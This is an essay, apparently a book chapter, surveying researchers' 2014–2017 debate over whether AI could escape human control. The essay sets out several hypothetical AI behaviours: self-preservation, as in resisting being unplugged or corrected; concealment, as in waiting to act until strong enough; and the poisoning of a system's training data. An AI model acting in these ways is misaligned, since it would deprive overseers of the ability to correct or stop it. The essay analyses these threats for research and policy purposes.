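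MIRI replied in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) that nobody was asking whether "a conspiracy of roombas and chatterbots" could take over the world. This was a little unfair, because Brooks had described the Roomba to show how far even a relatively purposeful robot was from general intelligence. Much of his list still applies to a machine without malevolence. Omohundro's chess robot needs no ill will to resist being unplugged, but it does need to know that people can unplug it and to have some way of stopping them. Brooks was right that no machine in 2014 came close to this. He was less convincing when he treated a machine's ignorance of people as reassuring. A Roomba that can't tell a person from a chair is safe because it is small and weak, but a powerful machine that took no account of people could do a lot of damage without intending to.

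The more important disagreement was about time. MIRI said that people could worry about general AI without being confident that it was near, and in November it had argued that making such a system safe would take several decades of preparation. If Brooks was right that general AI was centuries away, the work could wait. But his Robohub essay also cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They found that experts' predictions were no different from other people's, and that most tended to put it 15 to 25 years away. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess", and called the time scale "a completely open question". By that reasoning his own estimate was also a guess, and so a poor reason to put off work that might take decades.

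Some people likely to sympathise with MIRI agreed more with Brooks than with Musk. One commented on LessWrong, a forum where people had discussed AI risk for years, in the thread *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*. The commenter found Brooks a little glib but agreed with most of what he had written, and thought safety research was probably mostly premature.

### Performance and competence

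Brooks argued more carefully in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise And Danger* (2015), his answer to Edge's question. He wrote that words such as "think" and "intelligence" cover both a machine's performance on a specific task and the more general competence a person might have. He argued that people therefore generalise from performance to competence and greatly overestimate what machines can do.

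A chess program that can beat any human can't explain why a move is good, except by pointing to the positions it leads to. It can teach people only by playing against them, and it doesn't know that it is playing a game. An image-labelling program can report that a picture shows a baby with a stuffed toy. But according to Brooks, it might give the same label to a grotesque collage of baby parts, and it couldn't tell a robot where to reach to pick the baby up. Brooks thought that people who feared runaway AI because of what such programs could do were making the same mistake as someone who sees a more efficient car engine and expects warp drive.

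This is a good reason not to treat a victory at chess as a sign that general intelligence is near. Brooks repeated the distinction in a 2017 essay, and MIT News later quoted him applying it to humanoid robots. But he also claimed that the fears were "not even remotely well grounded", which doesn't follow. Bostrom's argument, for one, didn't depend on what chess programs could do. The chess example is also awkward for Brooks's case, since the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 won without any of the understanding that Brooks said it lacked.

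Brooks admitted that researchers had predicted their own field badly. Image labelling worked much better in 2014 than practitioners would have expected five years earlier. Backpropagation, the learning method behind it, was thirty years old, and many researchers had been sure it had no future. He said nobody knew how hard the next steps would be, or whether the approach would reach a dead end. These admissions make it hard to be as confident in his conclusion as he was.

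### Etzioni on intelligence and autonomy

Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. According to Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, Allen wanted it partly to counter messages that AI could threaten humanity. In December 2014, Etzioni argued in an article for the website Backchannel that AI would empower people, not exterminate them. *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a news item from the University of Washington's computer science department, quotes the main steps of his argument.

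He wrote that the dystopian vision was wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". He argued that a program that gets better at solving problems won't start pursuing its own purposes, just as a calculator doesn't start making its own calculations. He thought people confused intelligence with autonomy because they feared becoming irrelevant. He also said AI was at a very early stage, since no program could pass a science test for fourth-graders. He warned that people might die if unjustified fear held back useful advances.

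Etzioni was right that intelligence and autonomy are different, but the argument for AI risk doesn't require a machine to invent its own goals. In the paper-clip example, the machine causes harm by pursuing the goal it was built for too effectively.

LessWrong readers debated how much protection Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy gives. One wrote in *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us* that a "tool AI" is just one loop away from being an agent. If a program takes a goal and a description of the world and prints the best next action, a few more lines of code could make it carry out that action, update the description and repeat the process indefinitely, without anyone giving it a will. Another defended Etzioni, saying that anyone who thinks general intelligence and autonomy can't be separated would have to show it much more rigorously.

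The loop argument shows that keeping the two apart depends on what people choose to build, but not that they are inseparable, because somebody still has to add the loop. Etzioni's calculator example gives no reason to expect people to leave it out. He still drew the distinction three years later in a lecture, *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* (2017), using the Go-playing program AlphaGo as his example.

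Etzioni had once taken the safety of autonomous software very seriously. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) borrowed Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot must not harm people and asked how engineers could apply it. They asked how to formalise the rich but informal notion of harm, how an agent could avoid harmful actions without impractical amounts of computation, what it should do when its goals conflict with avoiding harm, and when it should stop a person from harming herself. They worked on some of these questions in technical detail, but they mainly wanted to warn colleagues that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe".

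Twenty years later, Russell gave GiveWell much the same reason for caring about safety. The 1994 paper wasn't about superintelligence, as a LessWrong commenter noted, and nothing in it commits Etzioni to Bostrom's conclusions. But it suggests that his scepticism didn't come from indifference to safety. He thought agents pursuing goals on people's behalf could do harm and that researchers should prevent it, but he didn't think more intelligence would make such agents a threat to humanity.

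### Norvig and the problem of wrong objectives

Norvig and Russell had already raised the worry about wrong objectives in their textbook. In *Ask Not Can Machines Think, Ask How Machines Fit Into The Mechanisms We Design* (2015), his answer to Edge's question, Norvig agreed with pessimists that nobody knew how to build large, complex AI systems safely, but added that nobody knew how to build other large, complex systems safely either. His example was the internal combustion engine, which had served people well but also caused pollution, political instability and a million deaths a year.

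Norvig applied this to a machine that picks whichever action leads to the best expected outcome. If its designers describe the wrong desires, they get the wrong results. But the framers of the US Constitution had made the same mistake by permitting slavery, and correcting it killed more than 600,000 people. He concluded that the problem arises in designing any system, and that adding AI "doesn't fundamentally change things".

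Of the sceptical replies in these months, Norvig's came closest to the actual argument, because it considered a machine given the wrong objective and did not depend on malice or consciousness. Its weakness is the Constitution example, where correcting the error was so hard because powerful people benefited from it and fought to keep it. Omohundro claimed that a capable machine would have a similar reason to defend a mistaken goal. If he was right, a system that could outwit the people trying to correct it would be worse than any of Norvig's cases.

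Norvig doubted that a machine could get that far ahead, because he thought that Good's idea of an intelligence explosion "fetishizes" intelligence as a single superpower. He had recently spent an hour reading and thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and was pretty sure that a mind a thousand times faster wouldn't have found one either. It would have had the equivalent of about six weeks, so he is probably right. He added that some problems need more computing power than anyone could have, however clever they are. But those limits apply to people too, and a machine wouldn't need to solve impossible problems to outwit people. Norvig's example does suggest that thinking faster helps little when the obstacle is other people's disagreement, which is a fair objection to the assumption that intelligence automatically brings power.

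He considered unemployment and inequality the most serious concern about future AI. Earlier technological revolutions had changed work over generations and led to new jobs, but this one might be much faster.

The contributors to Edge's January collection hadn't seen the other responses before submitting, as Omohundro (2015) noted in *Edge Essay*, so they weren't answering one another. The question they were given, which Boing Boing's *Very big thinkers ponder* (2015) reprinted, mentioned Lanier's exchange and asked whether AIs would have feelings or expect civil rights. That wording probably encouraged discussion of consciousness. In the same collection, Yudkowsky (2015) repeated in *The Value Loading Problem* that being concerned about superintelligence didn't mean expecting it soon.

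Other computer scientists gave very different answers. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* collected excerpts from 32 essays by people in computing. Bart Kosko wrote that learning algorithms mostly add and multiply and aren't likely to "suddenly wake up one day and take over the world". Josh Bongard thought researchers would sooner or later discover how to make machines instructed to survive, reproduce and improve, and that such machines would probably leave people very little time. Thomas Dietterich couldn't rule out an intelligence explosion but thought engineers could prevent one. The collection can't show how common these views were, because Edge chose whom to ask and MIRI's advisers and staff wrote four of the essays.

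## British researchers' divided replies to Stephen Hawking's warnings, 2014–2017

Stephen Hawking, the Cambridge physicist who had written the *Transcendence* article with Russell that spring, was the best-known person in Britain giving the warnings. On 2 December 2014 he said in a BBC interview that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Several British AI researchers said publicly that he was wrong. Others, including two professors at Imperial College London, had already come to take the possibility seriously.

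### The BBC interview

Hawking, who had motor neurone disease, gave the warning when asked about his new speech system. Intel had developed the system with help from SwiftKey, a British company whose software learned how he thought and suggested his next word. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that he considered primitive AI very useful but feared creating something that could match or surpass people. He said it would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded".

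Those two sentences summarize Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Hawking did not mention Omohundro's and Bostrom's reasons for expecting such a machine to do harm, so a researcher could answer everything he told the BBC without addressing those reasons.

Some newspapers added robots to Hawking's warning, though the words they quoted from him mention none. City AM began its story with a "robot revolution", and The Independent's *Stephen Hawking right about dangers of AI... but for the wrong reasons* said he had warned about "an army of intelligent robots". The BBC balanced Hawking with Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chat program Cleverbot, who was hopeful and believed people would stay in charge for "a decently long time". But Carpenter also expected full AI within a few decades, and thought nobody could know whether it would help people, ignore them or "conceivably" destroy them.

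### Winfield's chain of ifs

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, had argued in the Observer in August 2014, four months before the interview, that the risk depended on roughly the following chain of conditions. People would have to build an AI equal to a human. That AI would have to understand fully how it worked, and then succeed in making itself superintelligent. It would have to start consuming resources, by accident or out of malice, and people would have to fail to switch it off. Winfield thought this sequence improbable, though not impossible. Because he allowed that an AI could consume resources by accident, his argument, unlike much of Brooks's, didn't depend on malevolence.

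He did not assign probabilities to the steps. If each has a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent, but the result depends heavily on the figure chosen.

| Chance of each step | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

A 3 percent chance is low in the ordinary sense, but very high for extinction. With more than seven billion people alive in 2014, it amounts to over 200 million expected deaths, not counting anyone who would have lived later. Winfield later held up commercial aviation as a model of safety, and few people would board an aircraft with a 3 percent chance of crashing. If the chance of extinction were 0.001 percent, a sceptic could more reasonably argue that the effort should go to other problems. The argument therefore depends on how probable each step is, which calling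 it an "if" doesn't establish.

Multiplying also gives the wrong answer when people judge each step separately. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be an easy problem or a hard one, and nobody knows which. Each of Winfield's five steps has a 90 percent chance of happening if the problem is easy and a 10 percent chance if it is hard. Anyone asked about a single step should then answer 50 percent. Multiplying those answers gives about 3 percent, but the chance of all five steps happening is about 30 percent, because they would all happen 59 percent of the time if the problem is easy.

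Winfield's steps do seem to be linked in this way. A machine that could do all of a human engineer's work could presumably study its own design, and a superintelligent machine would be harder to unplug than one that was only as intelligent as its owners. Links between steps can also lower the risk. If a machine started taking resources while it was still weak, people would become alarmed and switch it off, though Bostrom feared that a machine would wait until it was stronger.

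The chain also describes only one route to disaster. An AI wouldn't have to understand or improve itself if human engineers kept improving it. Replacing those two steps with a single one, in which engineers take the machine past human level, gives about 6 percent at the same odds, and this route would be in addition to Winfield's. His list is still useful because it identifies several points at which people could prevent a disaster, but it doesn't show that they probably would.

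### Bishop and the limits of computation

Mark Bishop, professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, rejected the first step of Hawking's argument. *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* (Bishop, 2014), published in New Scientist in December 2014, argued that Hawking was wrong because computers would never replicate all human mental abilities, but right because machines without those abilities might still threaten humanity's future.

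Bishop gave three reasons for the first claim and expanded on them in a book chapter, *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* (2015). One was based on the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a program's instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols. His written answers satisfy Chinese speakers, but he doesn't understand what he has written. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

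Another was Bishop's own argument, called Dancing with Pixies. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that a robot feels something because its computer passes through a certain sequence of states. A rock also passes through a sequence of physical states over the same few seconds, and someone could pair its first state with the computer's first, its second with the computer's second, and so on. Under this pairing, the rock has run the same computation. If running the computation is enough for consciousness, the rock is conscious too, and so is everything else. Bishop thought people should reject that conclusion and therefore reject the idea that computers can be conscious. An obvious objection is that the robot's program would have done something different if its input had been different, whereas the pairing covers only what the rock actually did.

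Bishop took his third reason from the Oxford mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system able to express basic arithmetic contains a true statement it can't prove. Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see the statement is true, so mathematical insight must involve something other than computation. Critics answer that the mathematician can see this only if she knows the system is consistent, and she may have no way of knowing that about a system as complicated as a mind. Bishop acknowledged that philosophers had criticised arguments of this kind at length.

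He inferred a permanent "humanity gap" from the three arguments. He told The Independent that this gap meant a human working with any AI would always be more powerful than that AI alone, and that this would prevent the runaway improvement Hawking feared.

That doesn't follow from the Chinese room or the pixies, even if both arguments are sound, because only Penrose's argument implies a limit on what computers can do. The man in Searle's room gives good answers, and a machine could likewise plan, persuade and design better machines without understanding anything in Searle's sense. Its actions would matter far more to the people affected than whether it felt anything. Bishop also cited an experiment by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who found that imperceptible changes to a picture could make a neural network mislabel it. This was evidence of a real performance failure in the networks of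 the time, but not of a limit on every possible computer.

Another flaw in comparing a human-machine team with a lone machine is that the team needs the machine to cooperate. If an AI were working against its owners, knowing that they could have achieved more with its help would not reassure them.

### Stupid machines with weapons

Despite his own argument, Bishop still feared weapons that could attack without a human decision. He belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which the Sheffield roboticist Noel Sharkey had helped to found. Sharkey also preferred to focus on these weapons rather than on a hypothetical superintelligence. Bishop quotes Sharkey's argument, from a Human Rights Watch report, that humans understand one another "in a way that machines cannot". In the report's example, a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near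 a soldier. A human soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, but an autonomous weapon might identify two armed people and a third running towards it.

Bishop doubted that current or foreseeable machines could tell combatants from civilians, respond in proportion, and judge when force was necessary, as the law requires. He also worried about autonomous systems reacting to one another. In April 2011, two automated sellers on Amazon kept raising their prices in response to each other until a book about flies cost about $23.7 million. Two armies of robots on the Korean border could escalate a small incursion in the same way, with nuclear weapons nearby.

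Bishop called this artificial stupidity, though it has a lot in common with value misalignment. Each seller's program followed its pricing rule exactly, but the rule left out something any bookseller would have cared about, as the objective does in Russell's argument about omitted variables. Making the programs better at following the same rules wouldn't have helped.

In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), Alan Bundy of the University of Edinburgh argued that the threat comes from machines that are "too dumb", because people mistake skill at one task for general competence, as Brooks had also complained. For example, a medical system might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease outside its knowledge, and the doctor might believe it. Bundy wanted designers to give AI systems a model of their own limits, so that they could warn users and ask for help.

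Bundy had direct experience of a much larger case. In 1983 Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, in which satellites would detect Soviet missiles at launch and lasers would destroy them within seconds, too fast for a human to intervene. He was among the computer scientists who argued that a false alarm would probably start the war the system was meant to prevent. A moonrise and a flock of geese had set off earlier warning systems, and people had stepped in. Bundy and colleagues from Edinburgh met scientists from the Ministry of Defence, who admitted they agreed.

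The example is a good argument for keeping people in control, but it is hard to reconcile with Bundy's title. He began by claiming that dumb machines threaten individuals and not humanity, then granted that they could threaten humanity if people let them launch weapons of mass destruction.

Unlike Bishop, Bundy saw no barrier in principle to human-level AI. He objected to treating intelligence as a single scale, like IQ, on which machines were getting closer to people. Following the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman, he thought there were many kinds of intelligence and many directions of progress. Neither Deep Blue, the chess computer, nor Boss, the car that won an American robot race in 2007, could do the other's task. Bundy's point is sound, but a machine that was better than people at planning, deception and computer security could be dangerous however badly it did at other things.

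Bundy's most original argument was that people would choose to build a "zoo" of diverse machines, each clever enough for its task, rather than general-purpose ones. He borrowed an analogy from Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at Sussex. Engineers understand how birds fly and could build ever more accurate copies, but the cost would keep rising and aeroplanes already do the job. His argument might have been right about copies of the human mind, but a machine can be general without being a copy, and one system that handles a thousand tasks could be cheaper than a thousand systems. DeepMind, whose AlphaGo was one of his four examples of narrow AI, was openly trying to build a general system.

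In a letter published in Communications of the ACM, where Bundy's article had appeared, a reader called the article too limited. The reader objected that four systems could not represent the field, and cited deep learning's recent results in vision and speech, which had reached human performance on some benchmarks.

### Shanahan and Davison

Murray Shanahan, professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial, published *The Technological Singularity* in 2015. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a Slate Star Codex blog post from May of that year, reproduces the book's advance description. According to that description, Shanahan thinks human-level AI is difficult but theoretically possible, and that the move from there to superintelligence could be very rapid. Some superhuman systems might benefit people, and others "might go rogue". He sees both an existential threat and an existential opportunity, and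 argues that people have to imagine both outcomes to bring about the better one. This argument doesn't commit him to thinking that disaster is likely.

Andrew Davison, professor of robot vision at Imperial, invented MonoSLAM, a system that works out a camera's position while mapping its surroundings. He reached his view of AI on his own. In a statement on his website, which Slate Star Codex quotes, he wrote that since 2006 he had taken very seriously the idea that superhuman AI might change the world utterly within perhaps 20 to 30 years. He knew he was "going out on a limb" among scientists. He had found the futurist Ray Kurzweil's book sensational but mostly compelling, and he also saw evidence in his own field, where statistical methods and cheap processors were starting to produce what he considered superhuman feats.

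Davison predicted fast progress and enormous consequences, described himself as "definitely not in the super-optimistic camp", and wanted scientists and the public to talk about the possibility of machines escaping control. But he did not explain in the quoted statement how this might happen, so he supports Hawking less strongly than his place on a list of researchers concerned about risk might suggest.

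### The Commons inquiry of 2016

In March 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into robotics and AI, after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. At the first hearing, on 24 May, the Labour MP Graham Stringer apologised for asking "the 'Terminator' question", which was whether AI could get out of control, even in the medium term, as a self-aware weapons system does in the film.

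*Oral evidence* (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, 2016) records witnesses quickly dismissing the threat of machines like those Hawking warned about. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, thought that being drawn into science fiction would distract people from jobs and growth. Stephen Muggleton of Imperial, appearing for AAAI, agreed with him that such machines were a very long way off. Nick Jennings, from the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, said that "no one in this room would be troubled by that during their lifetime". When Stringer said that they weren't ruling it out, Philip Nelson of Research Councils UK replied that with proper use and regulation "those scenarios are headed off right away".

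A few minutes earlier, Jennings had been much less reassuring when asked how engineers could guarantee the behaviour of software that keeps learning. He replied that scientists hadn't worked out a general way to do it and needed to do basic research. Nelson agreed that it was a fundamental problem. Regulation can prevent a loss of control only if somebody can tell whether a system is safe, and both men had just testified that nobody could yet do that for software that keeps learning.

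The next panel included Owen Cotton-Barratt of Bostrom's institute at Oxford. He told the MPs that in several surveys the average AI expert gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by a date between 2040 and 2050, and a 10 percent chance of it in the 2020s. These estimates don't contradict Jennings outright, since human-level AI might not turn against people, but they make his confidence about lifetimes hard to justify, because a 40-year-old at the hearing would be 64 in 2040 and 74 in 2050. Cotton-Barratt thought it was too early for Parliament to settle the long-term questions, and asked only that rules made now should still work if the systems became radically more capable.

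Working scientists disagreed among themselves, even within one university, as the views of Shanahan, Davison and Muggleton show. At the hearing, though, the disagreement looked like one between working scientists and an outside institute.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, published in October 2016, quoted the warning by Hawking, Russell and their co-authors against dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction. In their summary, the MPs identified bias, transparency and verification as questions needing serious attention. The section on safety and control came closest to Omohundro's concern in mentioning work by DeepMind and Oxford on letting people interrupt a system without the system learning to avoid interruption. On the day of publication, the interim chair, Tania Mathias, said in Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on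 AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016) that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots of Star Wars.

The two camps favoured similar practical measures, which did not depend on agreement about superintelligence. Winfield wanted investigators to be able to inspect the logic behind a disastrous decision, and Cotton-Barratt also wanted decisions to be transparent. Tony Prescott of Sheffield, who had answered Hawking in *Why artificial intelligence isn’t a threat to humankind* (2015), told the committee that algorithms would replace human decision-makers in many areas. The Oxford and Cambridge institutes proposed a commission like Mary Warnock's on the ethics of IVF, and Jennings praised the same model. The MPs recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to identify principles, advise the government and encourage public discussion.

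### What separated the two sides

Experience with robots doesn't explain why the researchers disagreed. It might have made Winfield and Sharkey sceptical, as it seems to have made Brooks, but Shanahan and Davison also worked in robotics. So did Kevin Warwick of Reading, Bishop's former boss, who had predicted in 1997 that robots would soon match people and then subjugate them.

Bishop's views on the philosophy of mind explain his response, and the same may be true of the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi. In the Financial Times, Floridi (2016) called Musk mistaken and stressed that even the most impressive computers are versions of Turing's mathematical model and share its limits. But Bundy reached nearly the same practical conclusion as Bishop, although he rejected the idea that human thought is beyond science or imitation. Shanahan had also published on the philosophy of mind.

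Concern with present harms fits the sceptics much better. Bishop and Sharkey worried about weapons, Bundy about misplaced trust, and Winfield about accountability. But Hawking and Russell had also warned about autonomous weapons and economic dislocation in their own article. Bundy added that worrying about superintelligence "distracts" people from these harms, but he gave no evidence of work that had suffered. Bostrom had counted perhaps six people working full time on the control problem in 2014, so it can't have drawn many researchers away from other work, though it may have drawn newspapers' attention away from present harms.

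How soon the researchers expected general AI seems to explain more of the split than any of these, though with so few people the pattern could easily be chance. Bundy had lived through too many cycles of hype to expect the latest one to lead to general AI. Davison had been amazed by what computers had learned to do in his own specialty, and thought the rest might follow within a few decades.

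## The AAAI leaders' statements of 2015

In January 2015 Davison and Shanahan signed an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Russell's name came first, followed by those of Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, who was president of AAAI, and Eric Horvitz, the former president who had set up its 2008–2009 panel. Dietterich and Horvitz published a joint statement later that month and a revised version in October. They wrote under their own names, but because of their positions, the two versions were the closest thing to an official reply from the field that year.

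### What signing the open letter meant

The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had co-founded in 2014. Nearly 7,000 people had signed it by the time AAAI's magazine printed it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). They agreed that AI was progressing steadily, that its effect on society would probably grow, and that researchers could already do useful work on how to get its benefits while avoiding "potential pitfalls". The clause closest to the control problem was "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

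People could sign the letter without believing that AI could escape human control or kill everyone, or that superintelligence was possible. The letter mentions none of these and gives no dates or probabilities. Its examples of research are in a longer document with the same title by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015). Signers did not have to think every example worthwhile.

That is how Musk, Hawking and Yudkowsky came to sign the same text as sceptics such as Norvig and Etzioni. A signature was therefore poor evidence that a researcher feared superintelligence, but better evidence that they considered safety a respectable subject. That view may not have been new. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), Dietterich said that AI researchers already accepted safety as a legitimate topic, and that funding agencies were more interested in making systems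 more capable.

### What Dietterich and Horvitz already thought

In the same conversation, Dietterich said he saw no evidence that a chain reaction of self-improvement was likely, though he didn't rule one out. He said most learning systems couldn't run indefinitely because they ran out of memory. CALO, a military-funded assistant he had worked on in the 2000s, filled its disks in about a week. This limit explains why no system of the time was about to start such a chain reaction, but it is weak evidence about later systems. Engineers can add disks, and Dietterich noted that very few people had studied how a machine might learn to forget, so the problem may have been neglected rather than hard. He also doubted the incentives for building human-like general AI. Most AI researchers thought it was possible, he said, but he saw much less money in automating things that people already do well.

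In *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014), his plan for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, Horvitz asked whether people could lose control of AI, how that might happen, and what research would make it less likely. But he also wrote that people's anxieties needed attention "even if they are unwarranted", and he wanted to know whether fear might slow valuable research. He expected delays in using AI, in hospitals for example, to continue doing more harm than the dangers some people had described.

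Early in 2015, after receiving an AAAI prize, Horvitz was more definite. ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom* quotes him on the prospect of losing control of some kinds of intelligence: "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." He added that he thought people would be "very proactive". His confidence thus depended at least partly on people taking precautions, so it is a poor argument against taking them. In an essay about the prize, he called for vigilance about the risks. That July, in *The future of artificial intelligence*, he recalled that researchers in the 1950s had expected computers to do most human tasks within as little as two decades. "They thought things would go very quickly, and they didn't," he said.

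### The January statement

Dietterich and Horvitz introduced their statement in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a post on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research. The post appeared on 26 January, the week of AAAI's annual meeting in Austin. They named three important risks: programming errors, cyberattacks and what they called the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", after the tale of an apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop.

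Dietterich and Horvitz's example of this last risk was a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible. The car might drive at 300 miles per hour and run over pedestrians. They treated out-of-control superintelligence as another case of people failing to instruct a machine correctly. Many of the critics of 2014 had argued against the idea of malevolent or conscious machines. Dietterich and Horvitz improved on this by identifying the part of Bostrom's argument that concerns wrong objectives.

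They answered that this was "not a new problem". They said a system should work out what people intend, consider whether most people would find the requested behaviour reasonable, ask for directions when unsure, and always be open to feedback. This is good advice for designing a car, but for a much more capable machine it assumes what was in dispute, that the machine would act on people's intentions and accept correction. Such a machine might understand perfectly well that its owner didn't want pedestrians run over and still pursue the literal objective, because understanding a wish isn't by itself a reason to grant it. It might also resist correction, for the reason Omohundro gave. Russell and his colleagues didn't publish their off-switch game, which addresses that problem, until the following year.

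Dietterich and Horvitz then wrote that "AI doomsday scenarios belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact", which started an argument on LessWrong. The person who began the thread accused them of playing down existential risk. He thought that machines with enough common sense to recognise an unreasonable request were hopelessly beyond the state of the art. He also complained that the two men hadn't engaged with the idea that superintelligence makes control qualitatively harder, and suspected that they didn't expect superintelligence to happen.

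A reader posting as jsteinhardt replied that the excerpt was misleading because it stopped in the middle of a paragraph. In the lines that followed, Dietterich and Horvitz had written that a great deal of work remained. They had urged governments and philanthropists to fund it, and had said that nobody should put AI in control of dangerous systems without a high degree of assurance that it would behave safely. The original poster added the missing paragraphs and changed the thread's title to *(misleading title removed)*. But he stood by his main complaint, since the two men had written the sentence about science fiction.

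Each side was partly right about the text. Dietterich and Horvitz dismissed the doomsday scenarios, with little explanation in the disputed passage, but they wanted more money for safety research. A commenter who defended them understood them to mean that the public needn't panic about the Terminator because researchers had the matter under control. The first writer objected that they didn't, and that nobody in mainstream academic AI was working on how to control a superintelligence. That last claim was too sweeping, given Russell's efforts, but Bostrom had also found very few people working on the problem full time.

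### The October version and its five risks

In October, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) published *Rise of Concerns About AI*, which left out the line about science fiction and lowered the speed of the car in the example to 125 miles per hour. More significantly, they called for "deeper study" of how superintelligence or anything else might lead to even a temporary loss of control, and said that researchers must develop safety practices if they found a significant risk. They wrote that computer scientists should keep investigating even if they judged the danger to be "very small and far in the future".

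They still thought near-term problems mattered more, and now listed five.

- Programming errors had already caused deaths in ordinary software. Engineers test and validate the software in autopilots and spacecraft very carefully, but nobody could yet guarantee that a system built by machine learning would behave properly, especially in a situation its designers hadn't foreseen. Dietterich and Horvitz suggested giving such systems a separate process to watch what they do and intervene if it departs from the designer's intentions.
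- An attacker might alter the data from which a system learns, or the preferences it uses to weigh one outcome against another. The system would then work exactly as built but serve the attacker.
- The Sorcerer's Apprentice risk was still the car told to hurry to the airport. They now described many stories of runaway superintelligence as variations on it.
- Shared control between people and machines can fail at the moment of handover. Some airline accidents happened when pilots took over from an autopilot without having followed what it was doing. The January statement had mentioned these accidents but hadn't counted them as a separate risk.
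- AI could also change who gets the benefits of economic growth. They cited evidence that automation was partly responsible for the growing gap between economic output per person and median wages.

They also described a danger outside this list. Someone might connect an autonomous system to equipment that can synthesise billions of biologically active molecules, to a large part of the world's financial markets, or to major weapons. Such a system "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks". So although they doubted Good's intelligence explosion, they could imagine a catastrophe without one.

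The gentler wording doesn't seem to reflect a change of mind. In March, Stauth (2015) reported in *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* that Dietterich considered self-aware machines bent on extermination more science fiction than fact, although he also welcomed the "long-overdue attention" to AI's risks. At a military research conference in September, Dietterich said that AI had no threshold beyond which computers would suddenly conspire against people. According to FedScoop's *Why AI's future is risky (but not scary)* (2015), he saw the danger in autonomy and said, "We should never create fully autonomous systems." In a Communications of the ACM video that accompanied the October article, he mocked the idea that enough "smartonium" in one place would set off a chain reaction. He was still as doubtful about an intelligence explosion as he had been in April 2014,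 but he and Horvitz were asking colleagues to study it.

It is also unclear how many AAAI members agreed with them. In *Who Speaks for AI?* (Eaton, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), a collection of short essays by leading researchers, Dietterich presented the October article as an initiative of the society's officers, meant to put long-term fears "into perspective". He thought AAAI had the best claim to speak for the field. In the same collection, Barbara Grosz of Harvard asked which members get to decide what a society thinks, and how many dissenters it takes before an opinion stops being the society's. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford wrote that the silence of the professional societies had been "deafening", which suggests he didn't count the article as a reply.

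### The argument from computational complexity

In October, Dietterich and Horvitz gave one technical reason for doubting an intelligence explosion, which was that it conflicts with what computer scientists know about the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. Computational complexity is the study of how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. Their article has only a sentence on this, but Dietterich (2015) had explained the idea in January in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, his answer to Edge's question about thinking machines. He observed there that virtually all interesting reasoning problems are NP-hard.

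Suppose a planner has to make 50 yes-or-no decisions and must find a combination that satisfies a list of rules. There are 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵, and a computer that checks a billion a second needs 13 days to go through them all. Each extra decision doubles the time, so 100 decisions would take about 40 trillion years. Computer scientists call this problem satisfiability. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would also give a fast method for satisfiability and thousands of related problems. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

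This is a difficulty for the idea of an intelligence explosion. If a machine designs a successor twice as fast as itself, which does the same, and so on, the tenth successor will be about 1,000 times faster than the original. But if it solves problems by checking every combination, it can handle only 60 decisions in 13 days, compared with the original's 50, a gain of one decision per generation.

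The objection is weak because NP-hardness concerns exact answers to the hardest cases, and many practical problems have a structure that lets a program skip nearly all the combinations. Dietterich later gave the example of satisfiability problems in his presidential address. Between 1998 and 2010, the size of the problems that programs could solve in a fixed time grew 1,000-fold through many separate improvements in the algorithms. If computers had just doubled in speed every two years, a program that checked every combination could have handled only six more decisions by the end of that period.

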